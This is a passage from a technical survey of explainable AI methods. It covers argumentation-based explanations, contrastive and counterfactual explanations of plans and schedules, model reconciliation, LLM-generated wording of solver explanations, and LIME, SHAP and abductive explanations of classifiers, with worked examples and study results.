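The study cannot answer this question, because it compared the tool with manual work. Besides giving explanations, the tool calculated costs, drew charts of routes and working times, and listed changes that participants could apply. Any of these features could have made people faster. When Leigh asked 18 employees in the earlier round what they liked, the most common answers included the explanations, the ease of applying changes, and the clear display.

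A fairer test would give one group the complete tool and another the same tool without the explanations. Čyras, Karamlou and colleagues (2020) provide the closest evidence in *AI-assisted Schedule Explainer for Nurse Rostering*. Their program shows one explanation at a time and lists the changes that would help, starting with the one that saves the most time. They informally observed that its helpfulness differed noticeably with and without "explanations and actions", but they did not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the suggested changes. More than 30 surveys on the program's usability produced no statistically significant results, although most respondents found it usable and its explanations understandable.

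Even if a study showed that the explanations were useful, it would not show that argumentation was useful. The program removes an attack exactly when D + p < C, so a simpler program could check this inequality and print the same advice.

The case for argumentation therefore has to rest on how it helps the developers of such tools. It puts feasibility, efficiency and fixed decisions into a single format, which Leigh and colleagues could extend to skills and instruments. It also allowed Čyras and colleagues to prove that their program has an explanation exactly when a schedule fails one of the checks. These are real advantages, but a developer could prove the same thing about a program that used only the inequalities.

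### Arguments for and against a logic program's answer

Argumentation has a larger role in explaining *answer set programming*, the rule-based language from the opening section. A solution in this language, called an *answer set*, is a list of facts that doesn't show how they were derived. Rules in the language can include conditions such as "not rich parents", which hold unless the program can derive the opposite. These conditions are assumptions that further information could overturn, so they are natural targets for counterarguments.

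*Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (Schulz and Toni, 2014) turns each derivation into an argument based on facts and assumptions. One argument attacks another if it concludes the opposite of something the other assumes. The paper proves that a program's answer sets correspond exactly to the stable extensions of the resulting framework.

Their example is an eye doctor, Dr. Smith, whose patient Peter is short-sighted. Peter is a student, likes sports and is afraid to touch his own eyes. Dr. Smith is planning laser surgery, but the program recommends intraocular lenses, which a surgeon places inside the eye. The doctor could ask why the program rejected surgery, and an *attack tree* gives the answer:

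1. The argument for surgery assumes that Peter is not short of money.
2. A counterargument concludes that he is short of money, because he is a student and nothing indicates that his parents are rich.
3. Nothing attacks the counterargument, so the argument for surgery fails.

To explain a recommendation, the tree must contain a reply to every objection to it. Intraocular lenses face three objections, one for each alternative treatment. The argument for surgery fails for the reason just given. The argument for glasses depends on the assumption that Peter does not care about practicality, but the program infers from his interest in sports that he cares about it. The argument for contact lenses fails because he is afraid to touch his eyes.

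This explanation gives Dr. Smith something to check. If Peter's parents are rich, the counterargument fails and the program has two answer sets, one with surgery and one with intraocular lenses. The doctor's plan is then one of two acceptable options. A list of the rules that led to intraocular lenses would not have drawn attention to the parents' money so directly. Like MYCIN, however, the program cannot justify its rules, such as the one that links an interest in sports with practicality.

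Attack trees can also be unhelpful. A tree needs only one successful attacker to reject an argument, and there may be several to choose from. A different tree rejects surgery because Peter should have corrective lenses. But the argument for corrective lenses assumes that he will not have surgery, so a tree that uses the same reply each time repeats these two arguments forever. Schulz and Toni's definition allows such infinite trees.

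The software for argumentation is also limited. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* lists argumentation as one of 15 ways to explain answer sets, and reports that the tool for it does not support *choice rules*, which let a program select among options. Answer set programs commonly use choice rules to generate candidate solutions, so the tool cannot explain many practical programs, including rostering programs that use these rules.

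### Dialogue as a form of explanation

An attack tree can be read as a debate in which one side makes a claim, the other objects and the first replies. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) observes that most existing explanations of logical answers are either sets of facts or proofs, and describes dialogue games as a way to determine and explain which claims are acceptable. Schulz and Toni justify their use of argumentation by citing earlier research that found arguments and attacks useful for explanation.

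The main objection, raised by Čyras and colleagues from within the field, is that most argumentation-based explanations make the user follow chains of arguments, which can be long, to find out why a claim succeeds. Their own explanations therefore stop after one step and mention at most two assignments. Čyras and colleagues consider these easier to understand but did not test them on readers.

Which form is better depends on the question. One step is enough for a nurse who wants to know whether a colleague could take a job, because the answer depends only on the hours. Dr. Smith needs at least two, since the case against surgery depends on an assumption that the doctor may be able to correct. But the debate about Peter involves only four treatments and a few facts. In a program with hundreds of rules, there could be several new objections to every reply, and the tree would have to include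 an answer to each.

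## Explaining why a plan was chosen over an alternative

Dr. Smith asked why the program had recommended intraocular lenses rather than laser surgery. The right answer to a contrastive question like this depends on which alternative the person has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than anything else, but not why he robbed at all.

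Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions about them. Of the 168, 157 began with "why", and the researchers classified 151 (90%) as contrastive questions about a decision in the plan. In 75 of these, the largest group, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. In another 35 they asked why the plan used one action and not another at a certain point, and in 17 they asked why an action was missing. The rest concerned order and timing. The 90% figure partly reflects the classification, because almost any "why" question fits the contrast between including an action and leaving it out.

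The study was about plans for problems that the participants already understood. Krarup and colleagues report that users of an automated drilling system first asked general questions to check the problem description, and asked about particular actions only once they trusted the description.

### Adding the alternative and solving again

The basic way to answer a contrastive question is to add the user's alternative to the problem as a constraint and run the solver again. Suppose Dina, Emil and Freya split a shop's morning, afternoon and evening shifts, one each. Dina has a class in the morning. Freya has no key, so she cannot lock up in the evening. The shop pays for a taxi home after the evening shift, which costs 10 euros for Dina and 30 for Emil. The solver looks for the cheapest plan and gives Emil the morning, Freya the afternoon and Dina the evening.

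| Question | Result with the alternative added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why can't Dina have the afternoon while Emil keeps the morning? | no plan | Freya would have to work the evening, and she has no key |
| Why does Dina have the evening and not Emil? | the best plan costs 30 euros | it would cost 20 euros more, and Freya would have to move to the morning |
| Why does Emil have the morning and not Freya? | the best plan costs 10 euros | there is no reason, because both plans are equally good |

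When no plan exists, the program extracts an unsatisfiable core. For the first question, the core contains the two wishes, the rule that everyone works a different shift, and Freya's missing key. When a plan exists, the program can show it next to the original so the user sees what else would change.

The example also shows why the alternative has to be clear. If Dina just asks "Why do I have the evening?", she may mean "and not the morning", in which case the answer is her class. If she means "and not the afternoon", the answer is the 20 euros.

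Krarup and colleagues built this procedure for planners. Their program translates each question into a constraint, adds it to the problem description and runs the same planner on the result. The user compares the two plans and can then add further constraints. The process ends when the user accepts either the explanation or one of the new plans, so it is as much a negotiation as an explanation. It requires the user and the planner to use the same names for actions and objects, and it assumes that the user's understanding of each action largely matches the planner's model.

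### A price or a reason

Telling someone that an alternative plan "would cost 20 euros more" gives them the price difference but not the reason. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025) cite research on human explanation in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* to argue that causes serve people better than numerical comparisons. Their method, X-MILP, works on *mixed-integer linear programs*, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints, a linear objective and some variables that must be whole numbers.

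X-MILP adds the user's alternative as a constraint, along with a second constraint that the new solution must be at least as good as the original. Any worse alternative then makes the problem unsatisfiable, so the program can always return a core. In the shop example, it would add "Emil works the evening" and "taxis cost at most 10 euros". The core would be these two constraints and Emil's fare of 30 euros.

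A core can take one of three forms:

- If it contains the user's alternative and ordinary constraints only, the alternative is impossible.
- If it also contains the limit on cost, the alternative is possible but worse.
- If there is no core, the alternative is as good as the original.

This method avoids solving a second optimisation problem. On 1,440 project-scheduling problems with eight kinds of question, finding a core took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds for solving the original problem. It was much slower on some auction problems, where the program has to choose the most valuable set of compatible bids. For one type of medium-sized auction, finding a core took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as solving the original problem. The cores came from the commercial solver CPLEX, which does not guarantee the smallest possible core. A program that does guarantee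 this took about 40,000 times as long on average, and in about 70% of cases its core was the same size as the one from CPLEX.

Lera-Leri and colleagues are right that the price of an alternative doesn't explain why it was rejected, but their core omits that price. A manager who learns only that Emil's evening shift would break the limit on cost cannot tell whether the difference is 20 euros or 2,000. That difference may matter more than the reason to someone deciding whether to grant a request.

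*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) explains a choice by comparing the costs of the chosen value and the alternative under each constraint. In these problems, several programs each control some of the variables and exchange messages to find a solution with a low total cost. In one example with three variables, the first variable has a value of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 under each of two constraints, for a total of 2. Changing its value to 0 would raise those costs to 2 and 3, for a total of 5. A shorter explanation includes only the cost of 3, which already exceeds the current total of 2.

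Their study tested whether people prefer the shorter kind. The 130 participants read about a scheduler that had put two meetings in the afternoon and evening, and saw two explanations of why it had not chosen noon and afternoon. The explanations differed in how many attendees' preferences they mentioned. After excluding three people who failed the attention checks, Rachmut and colleagues obtained these results:

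| Comparison | Found the shorter one easier | Would give the shorter one to others |
|---|---|---|
| Two preferences or three | 41 of 64 (64%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Two preferences or four | 51 of 63 (81%) | 49 of 63 (78%) |

All four results are statistically significant. But participants saw both explanations side by side and picked one, so the study measured which they preferred, not how well they understood either.

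Rachmut and colleagues also simplify the comparison by keeping every variable not mentioned in the question at its current value. This is quick, but it can make an alternative look worse than it is. In the shop example, if only Emil moved to the evening, two people would work the evening and nobody would work the morning. The alternative would seem impossible, even though rearranging all three people's shifts costs only 20 euros more.

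Sometimes the comparison shows that the user's alternative is better. Many distributed programs stop at a solution that no change to a single variable can improve. In one set of tests, Rachmut and colleagues compared such solutions with the best alternative values for three to nine variables at once. The alternative was better in 14% to 22% of cases, so no valid explanation existed. Čyras and colleagues' test for efficient schedules considers only single moves and swaps, so it can also miss better schedules that require several changes at once.

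### What would have to change

Emil may accept that the evening shift would cost more and ask what would have to change for him to get it. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the problem that would make the desired outcome optimal. If only Emil's fare can change, it would have to fall from 30 euros to 10, at which point both plans would cost the same.

*Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) credits this idea to Anton Korikov, Alexander Shleyfman and Chris Beck, who applied it to optimisation in 2021 using *inverse optimisation*. This method starts with a plan and looks for the costs, as close as possible to the real ones, that would make that plan the best. Korikov and Beck then extended the method to constraint programming.

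"Smallest" depends on which data may change and how one measures the change. Dina's fare could rise by 20 euros instead, or hers could rise by 10 while Emil's falls by 10. The total change is the same each time, but only a change in his own fare is useful to Emil, who might cycle home. The program therefore needs information about what each person can influence.

No change in costs would give Freya the evening, because a hard constraint rules it out. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* handles such cases by changing the constraints. It adapts QuickXplain, the algorithm that found a preferred conflict in the car order, to loosen a constraint instead of removing it. The buyer who wanted a convertible with leather seats would then learn that raising the budget from 3,000 to 3,100 is enough, which is more useful than being told to drop the budget altogether.

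Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck wrote their paper with the General Data Protection Regulation in mind. Their method shows how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of answer the Court of Justice later suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But a counterfactual may leave the reason for a decision unclear. Emil could learn that a fare of 10 euros would get him the evening without learning that Dina's fare is the one he has to match.

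### When the user has different facts

All the answers so far use the planner's description of the problem. If Emil believes that his taxi costs 8 euros, the plan looks like a mistake to him, and correcting that belief would help him more than comparing plans. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines explanation as such a correction. Given both the planner's and the user's descriptions of the world, the program looks for changes to the user's description that would make the plan optimal there too.

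Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the best plan is to pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. A user who doesn't know about the danger thinks that the robot can move at any time and sees no reason to tuck the arm. The user's description differs from the planner's in three ways, because it omits these facts:

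- moving requires a tucked arm;
- moving requires a lowered torso;
- tucking the arm lowers the torso.

The first fact alone is enough to explain the plan, because a user who knows it can see that no shorter plan works. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a *minimally complete* explanation.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π under description M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan under M. The planner's plan π* has the lowest cost under the planner's own description. An explanation is complete if it changes the user's description into a new one, M′, for which C(π*, M′) = C*(M′). Every change has to agree with the planner's description, so the program cannot make up a fact to justify the plan. To find the shortest complete explanation, the program searches through sets of changes and checks whether each set makes π* optimal.

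A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. If the user later learns that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. An explanation is *monotonic* if no further correction can undo it. For Fetch, adding that tucking the arm lowers the torso is enough to make the explanation monotonic. Listing every difference between the descriptions would always work too, but the list may be far too long.

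Chakraborti and colleagues make two strong assumptions. They assume that the program has the user's description in the same formal language as the planner's, though they acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn this description. They also assume that the user can work out the best plan as well as the planner can, so that correcting the facts is sufficient. A follow-up study, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), says that even with a description of the user's beliefs, it is hard to account for a person's mental abilities and preferences. There may also be several shortest explanations. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users do not find them equally valuable, although in theory they are equivalent.

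The method also treats the planner's description as the correct one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) likewise describes the task as a search over the information that a program could give the user. But if a neighbour has offered to drive Emil home for free, the planner's description is wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a user could respond by asking for a change to it, but their method does not cover that. Krarup and colleagues' procedure does not need the user's description, since users add constraints until the plan fits what they know. However, a constraint that gives Emil the evening does not correct his fare, so the program would still report that the plan costs 20 euros more.

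### Whether the answers help people plan

In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested a way of explaining a plan that cannot meet all of a user's goals. A parent planning an afternoon might want to go shopping, take one child to football and another to a music lesson, but lack the time for all three. If the parent asks why the plan leaves out shopping, the answer is that including it would mean giving up the music lesson. The program derives these answers from the minimal conflicts among the user's goals, which it computes in advance.

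The study used three problems: a parent's afternoon with 25 conflicts, parcel deliveries with 37, and a Mars rover's tasks with 102. Forty people worked on each problem, and half of them could ask questions. Each goal had a point value. Participants chose goals, received a plan that met them if one existed, and tried again. They earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high score. Neither the planner nor the explanations took the points into account, so participants had to find the best combination of goals themselves.

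People with explanations tended to score higher. The difference was clearest on the problem about the parent's afternoon. On the delivery problem it appeared only after 12 minutes, and on the rover problem it had disappeared by 21 minutes. The advantage on the rover problem was larger among people who had taken part in an earlier round. About three quarters of the participants worked on at least two of the problems, so the three results come from overlapping groups.

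The way participants were excluded weakens the comparison. Eifler and colleagues excluded 11 of the 50 people who could ask questions because they never asked any. The group without explanations had no such requirement and lost only two people, who had not done the task properly. The people excluded for asking nothing may have been less motivated or more confused, and similar people remained in the other group. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the exclusions rather than the explanations.

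Participants' comments showed two limits of these explanations. Three people could not tell whether achieving one goal ruled out just one of the other goals in a conflict or all of them. In a minimal conflict, giving up any one goal is enough, but Eifler and colleagues say "all" when they discuss the confusion. Among the people who received no explanations, seven wanted to ask which goals conflicted, but 13 wanted to ask how the problem worked, for example whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. Those 13 needed facts about the planner's description, which a list of conflicts doesn't include and model reconciliation is meant to supply.

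### Templates compared with a language model

The program in that study accepted only a fixed set of questions and answered them with sentence templates. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model between the user and the explanation program. The language model identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns. The explanation program then computes either the conflicts between goals or the smallest sets of goals to give up, and the language model turns the result into a reply. If a parent has planned to take the children to a match and asks how to find time to cook dinner, the program returns the set {match}. The language model might then write that the parent would have to cancel the match.

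The researchers compared this system with a template version in a study of 131 people. Participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. The best possible score was 27.

| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the best score | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores is not statistically significant, but people with the language model gave significantly higher ratings on two questions about how helpful the explanations were. Those who asked it more questions also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such relationship. The conversations may have helped, or keener participants may have both asked more questions and planned better.

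The lower number of questions is misleading, because the language model could turn one question into many. Participants often asked whether they could add any other goal to their plan, which made the explanation program check each remaining goal. On average, their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 checks. A template interface could offer the same feature as a button, so part of the advantage in helpfulness may not come from natural language. Participants in an early trial had struggled to think of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues added suggestions, which accounted for 62% of the questions in the language-model group.

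The study had no group without explanations. Fouilhé and colleagues justify this by citing an earlier study, which found that explanations of conflicts are better than none. The doubts about how the earlier study selected its participants therefore also apply to this justification.

### Graphs of reasons and LLMxMIP

Explaining a conflict between two goals takes one sentence, but explaining a core with ten constraints takes some organisation. Lera-Leri and colleagues arrange the constraints of a core in a *graph of reasons*, where each constraint is a node and a line joins two constraints that share a variable. An expert writes a sentence template for each type of constraint, such as "Activity j must be completed", and the program labels the nodes with these templates.

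The graph is always connected. Suppose a core split into two groups of constraints with no variable in common. Each group would be satisfiable by itself, because removing any constraint from a core makes it satisfiable. The two solutions would involve different variables, so together they would satisfy the whole core, but a core is unsatisfiable. Every reason is therefore linked to the user's question, directly or through other reasons.

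The same research group later added a language model to write the explanation. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* presents the new system, LLMxMIP, using a computing degree with six semesters that starts in autumn. The recommended plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and a student asks why it is not in semester 4. The core has eight reasons besides the student's alternative:

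- Programming Fundamentals can appear only once in the plan;
- it must come before Programming Techniques;
- it must come before Object Oriented Programming;
- Programming Techniques runs only in spring;
- Object Oriented Programming runs only in spring;
- one of these two must come before Operating Systems Programming;
- Operating Systems Programming runs only in autumn;
- Operating Systems Programming is compulsory.

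If the student took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, both follow-on subjects would have to wait until semester 6. That is too late, because the last chance to take Operating Systems Programming is in semester 5.

LLMxMIP gives the language model the question, the relevant part of the plan, the eight reasons and a list of which reasons are connected. To test whether the connections help, the researchers generated 65 pairs of explanations for each of two problems, degree planning and project scheduling. Only one explanation in each pair came from a prompt that included the connections. *Completeness* is the share of the reasons that an explanation mentions. The *Gunning Fog Index* estimates how many years of education a reader needs.

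| | Degree plans, with graph | Degree plans, without | Projects, with graph | Projects, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
| Words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| Gunning Fog Index | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The graph made no real difference for cores with fewer than five reasons, and helped most for those with five to ten. For the question about semester 4, the explanation with the graph included all eight reasons. The explanation without the graph included three and was vague about the rest, stating that "university rules may restrict when certain subjects can be taken".

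The two prompts also listed the reasons in a different order, so the connections may not account for the whole improvement. The researchers ran the tests in March 2025 with GPT-4o, which led a public ranking at the time, and newer models may need the graph less. A Fog Index of almost 21, which corresponds to almost 21 years of education, also seems high for explanations meant for bachelor's students.

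Rachmut and colleagues found a preference for shorter explanations, but their shorter explanations were still sufficient because one large cost was enough to settle the comparison. Leaving reasons out of a core is riskier. For example, if an explanation does not mention that Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, the remaining reasons no longer rule out semester 4. A shorter text can still be better if the reader already knows the missing reason, but LLMxMIP has no information about what a student knows.

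### Errors in translating the question

A solver can correctly answer the wrong question. LLMxMIP reduces this risk by using question templates written by an expert, ten for degree plans and eight for projects, each with a fixed translation into constraints. The experiments used questions generated from these templates, so they did not test whether a student's own words would lead to the right template.

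Even experts can translate the same question in two ways. The 2025 paper by Lera-Leri and colleagues includes a template for asking why a group of activities finishes at a certain time. The question is translated as "not all of them finish then" in a table, but as "none of them finishes then" in the text. If one of two activities could finish at a different time but not both, the solver would find an alternative under the first translation and produce a core under the second.

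Fouilhé and colleagues let people type questions in their own words, which makes mistakes more likely. They checked 100 questions by hand, and the language model had correctly identified both the type of question and its goals in 91. In most of the other nine, it asked for an unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up. The second mistake is more serious because the model then replies without a new computation.

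The system first restates the question to the user, which catches many misunderstandings. But the language model writes this restatement in the same step as the formal question, so it could restate the question correctly and still send the wrong goal to the explanation program. Generating the restatement from the formal question with a template would prevent this mismatch. Fouilhé and colleagues switched off the part of the system that translates new goals into formal language, so that everyone would work on the same problem. The study therefore did not test what is probably the hardest translation.

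### Errors in wording the answer

A language model can also invent a reason where none exists. The same student could have taken Programming Fundamentals in semester 3 without making the plan any worse. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o only the plan and the data and asked why the subject was not in semester 3, it answered that taking it then would violate the order of prerequisites. The question implied that something was wrong with semester 3, and the answer followed that implication. LLMxMIP avoids this error because the solver finds no core, so the system reports that the alternative is equally good.

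When there is a core, the solver guarantees the reasons but not the language model's description of them. The explanation for semester 4 states that both Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming must come before Operating Systems Programming, but the rule requires only one of them. A student who believed the explanation would think the recommended plan breaks the rules, because the plan omits Object Oriented Programming. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* nevertheless describes this explanation as free of mistakes and counts the rule as mentioned, because completeness measures only whether a reason appears in the text, not whether it is stated correctly.

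Fouilhé and colleagues also did not measure whether their reworded explanations were correct. Their language model may select and summarise conflicts, which makes replies shorter but gives it more opportunities to change the meaning. Showing the solver's reasons, in their template wording, below the generated text would be a simple safeguard for both systems.

LLMxMIP plans a user study in which bachelor's students will rate how satisfying, useful and complete the explanations are. Ratings alone are unlikely to reveal that an "or" has become an "and", because students who see only the finished paragraph have nothing to compare it with.

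## One classifier explained by sampling and by logic

LLMxMIP starts from reasons that a solver has already established. The most widely used methods for explaining learned classifiers have no such reasons and instead run the classifier on many inputs and summarise the results.

Suppose a program has learned from a bank's past loans to approve (1) or refuse (0) an application. It uses three yes/no answers: whether the applicant has a guarantor (x₁), has repaid an earlier loan (x₂) and has a steady job (x₃). The result is a *decision tree*, which asks one question at a time until it reaches an output. This tree has five paths:

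| Guarantor (x₁) | Repaid a loan (x₂) | Steady job (x₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | not asked | 0 |
| no | yes | not asked | 1 |
| yes | yes | not asked | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 |

Hana has no guarantor, has repaid a loan and has no steady job. The tree approves her application after two questions.

### LIME fits a simple model to nearby inputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue for treating learned models as black boxes, because one method can then explain any of them. Their own method, LIME, has four steps:

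1. Make variations of Hana's application by changing some of the answers at random.
2. Run the classifier on each variation.
3. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, and report its weights.

Three yes/no answers allow only eight different applications, so LIME could use all of them here. If each changed answer halves the weight of a variation, the sum with the smallest weighted squared error is

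g = (1 + 3x₁ + 24x₂ + 3x₃) / 27.

For Hana, g is 25/27, which is close to the tree's output of 1, and nearly all of it comes from the repaid loan.

The fidelity of a substitute model like g is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original. Rounded to 0 or 1, g agrees with the tree on seven of the eight applications, or on 96% if closer applications count for more. The exception is Ivo, who has a guarantor and a steady job but has not repaid a loan. The tree approves his application, but g is only 7/27 for it.

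Even with high fidelity, the weights do not show whether Hana's repaid loan was enough by itself. They also depend on how LIME defines "close". If all eight applications counted equally, the weight of a guarantor would rise from 1/9 to 1/4. With more inputs, LIME has to use a random sample, so two runs can give different weights.

### SHAP shares out the credit

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It uses the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in a set S have Hana's values and the others vary. With m inputs, the score of input i is

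φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. This equals the average change in v when someone reveals Hana's answers one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

Suppose all eight applications are equally common. The tree approves five of them, so the average output is 5/8 before anyone reveals an answer. The repaid loan comes first in two of the six orders, where it raises the average by 3/8, from 5/8 to 1. In the other four orders the average has already fallen to 1/2, so the repaid loan raises it by 1/2. Its score is therefore (2 × 3/8 + 4 × 1/2) / 6 = 11/24. The missing guarantor and the missing job each lower the average by 1/8 when revealed first and change nothing otherwise, so each scores −1/24.

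SHAP guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average, and that difference is 3/8 here. But an input with a large score did not necessarily matter more to the decision than one with a small score. Suppose that 90% of applicants have a guarantor, 90% have repaid a loan and 10% have a steady job, independently of one another. Ivo's scores are then 0.04 for his guarantor, −0.42 for not having repaid a loan and 0.48 for his job. Yet the tree would have refused him without the guarantor, and its decision would have been the same if he had repaid a loan.

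Among applicants in general, not having repaid a loan is unusual and makes approval much less likely, so one could defend the SHAP scores as a description of that general pattern. But someone who reads them as reasons for this particular decision will misunderstand it.

### A minimal set of inputs that fixes the output

An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of inputs that fixes the output whatever values the other inputs take. Let κ be the classifier and v the input to explain. A set X of inputs is sufficient if

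for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

It is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is.

Hana's only abductive explanation is {x₂}, because the tree approves everyone who has repaid a loan. For Ivo it is {x₁, x₃}. An applicant with all three advantages has both explanations, and either is correct.

The path that Hana's application follows through the tree also tests x₁. If the bank used this path as its explanation, it would tell her that it approved the loan because she has no guarantor and has repaid a loan. She might conclude that a guarantor would have counted against her. A path can therefore include an irrelevant condition even when anyone can read the tree.

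The table compares the three kinds of explanation for Hana, with equally common applications for SHAP. Negative numbers count against approval.

| Hana's answer | LIME | SHAP | Abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | −0.11 | −0.04 | not needed |
| Repaid a loan | 0.89 | 0.46 | needed |
| No steady job | −0.11 | −0.04 | not needed |

LIME and SHAP both correctly rank the repaid loan first, but neither shows that the other two answers could change without affecting the decision.

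Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, blames such problems in SHAP on the averages, not on Shapley's formula. Researchers have proposed keeping the formula but replacing the average v(S) with a function that depends on whether S is sufficient. If v(S) is 1 when S is sufficient and 0 otherwise, Hana's repaid loan scores 1 and her other answers score 0. Ivo's guarantor and job score 1/2 each, and his missing repayment scores 0.

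### The solver as a tool of explanation

Here the tree produces the answer and the solver only helps to explain it, whereas in earlier sections the solver produced the answer that people wanted to understand. As Marques-Silva describes, finding an abductive explanation amounts to finding a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), like those for the car order. The hard constraints are the tree and the opposite output, and the soft constraints are the input values.

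For Hana, the opposite output is a refusal. The tree refuses an application only if it blocks all three paths that lead to approval, which gives three hard clauses:

- x₁ or not x₂;
- not x₁ or not x₂;
- not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃.

The soft constraints are "not x₁", "x₂" and "not x₃". Together with the hard clauses they are unsatisfiable, because the tree approves Hana's application. The deletion algorithm tests them in turn:

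| Answer tested | Answers left | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| not x₁ | x₂, not x₃ | unsatisfiable | delete |
| x₂ | not x₃ | satisfiable | keep |
| not x₃ | x₂ | unsatisfiable | delete |

Only x₂ remains. If x₂ is true, the first clause requires a guarantor and the second rules one out.

Here, a minimal correction set is a minimal set of answers whose change could reverse the decision. Researchers call it a *contrastive explanation*. Ivo has two, {x₁} and {x₃}, because losing either his guarantor or his job would lead to a refusal. The hitting-set duality from the car order holds for these sets too, so algorithms like MARCO can list all the explanations.

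Decision trees are simple enough to explain without a solver. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) first shows how to test for redundant inputs with at most one solver call per input, then gives a fast method that needs no solver. One such method compares Hana's path with every path to a refusal to find where they differ. The path "no guarantor, no repaid loan" differs from hers on x₂, and the path "guarantor, no repaid loan, no job" differs on x₁ and x₂. Any set that includes at least one difference from each path is sufficient, and {x₂} is the minimal one.

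The logical guarantee also depends on the program that computes the explanation. Marques-Silva cites some work on certifying such explanations, and a 2025 study that found bugs in PyXAI, a publicly available program that computes them. The same difficulty led researchers to add proof logs to solvers.

### Sampling-based explanations that logic refutes

A logical check can show when an explanation does not support the decision it is meant to explain. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) illustrate this in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* with two friends who apply to the same bank. The bank refuses one of them, citing an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. It approves the other and gives the same reasons, so those two facts alone cannot have determined both decisions.

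They report that earlier experiments found similar situations up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and learned models. The explanations came from methods that treat the model as a black box. That figure is the worst case, so it doesn't indicate the typical error rate.

The test is also stricter on some methods than on others. LIME and SHAP return numbers, and a large number does not mean that the input is sufficient to fix the output. The test is fairer to Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, because Anchors returns a set of conditions that should fix the output. But Anchors aims only for a high probability, and an explanation fails a logical check if it has a single counterexample. The result therefore shows that people should not treat such explanations as rules without exceptions, though a refused applicant would probably read them that way.

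### How often tree paths contain redundant reasons

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, looked for redundant tests in trees from two learning programs, IAI and ITI, using public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's tested at least one *feature* (input variable) that was not needed for the abductive explanation. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible combinations of feature values, respectively.

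Izza and colleagues also found redundant paths in all 24 trees they took from textbooks, surveys and other publications, which had presented the trees as readable examples. In trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for the most accurate tree with few leaves, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. In a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions, one path checks five squares, but its output is certain once X holds the two right-hand corners.

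A better learning program cannot always avoid this. Suppose a tree must raise an alarm if any of ten sensors is on. Whatever order it checks them in, it has a path on which the first nine are off and the tenth is on. This path contains ten tests, although the last is enough by itself to explain the alarm. Izza and colleagues prove the same for any number of inputs.

The loan tree would be better if it tested for the repaid loan first, because it would then approve Hana after one test. But every tree for this classifier has some redundancy. The only minimal reasons for approval are a repaid loan, and a guarantor together with a job. An applicant with all three matches both reasons but can follow only one path, so the approving paths cannot all be minimal reasons.

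Redundant tests are common, but removing them often shortens an explanation only slightly. *A Pinch of XAI from a KR Perspective* (Marquis, Audemard and colleagues, 2021) compares the average length of paths and minimal explanations on 20 datasets. On 18 of them, the minimal explanations were shorter by less than one condition on average. For the Adult dataset, the average fell from 17.4 conditions to 16.5. The largest reduction was from 33.8 to 30.3.

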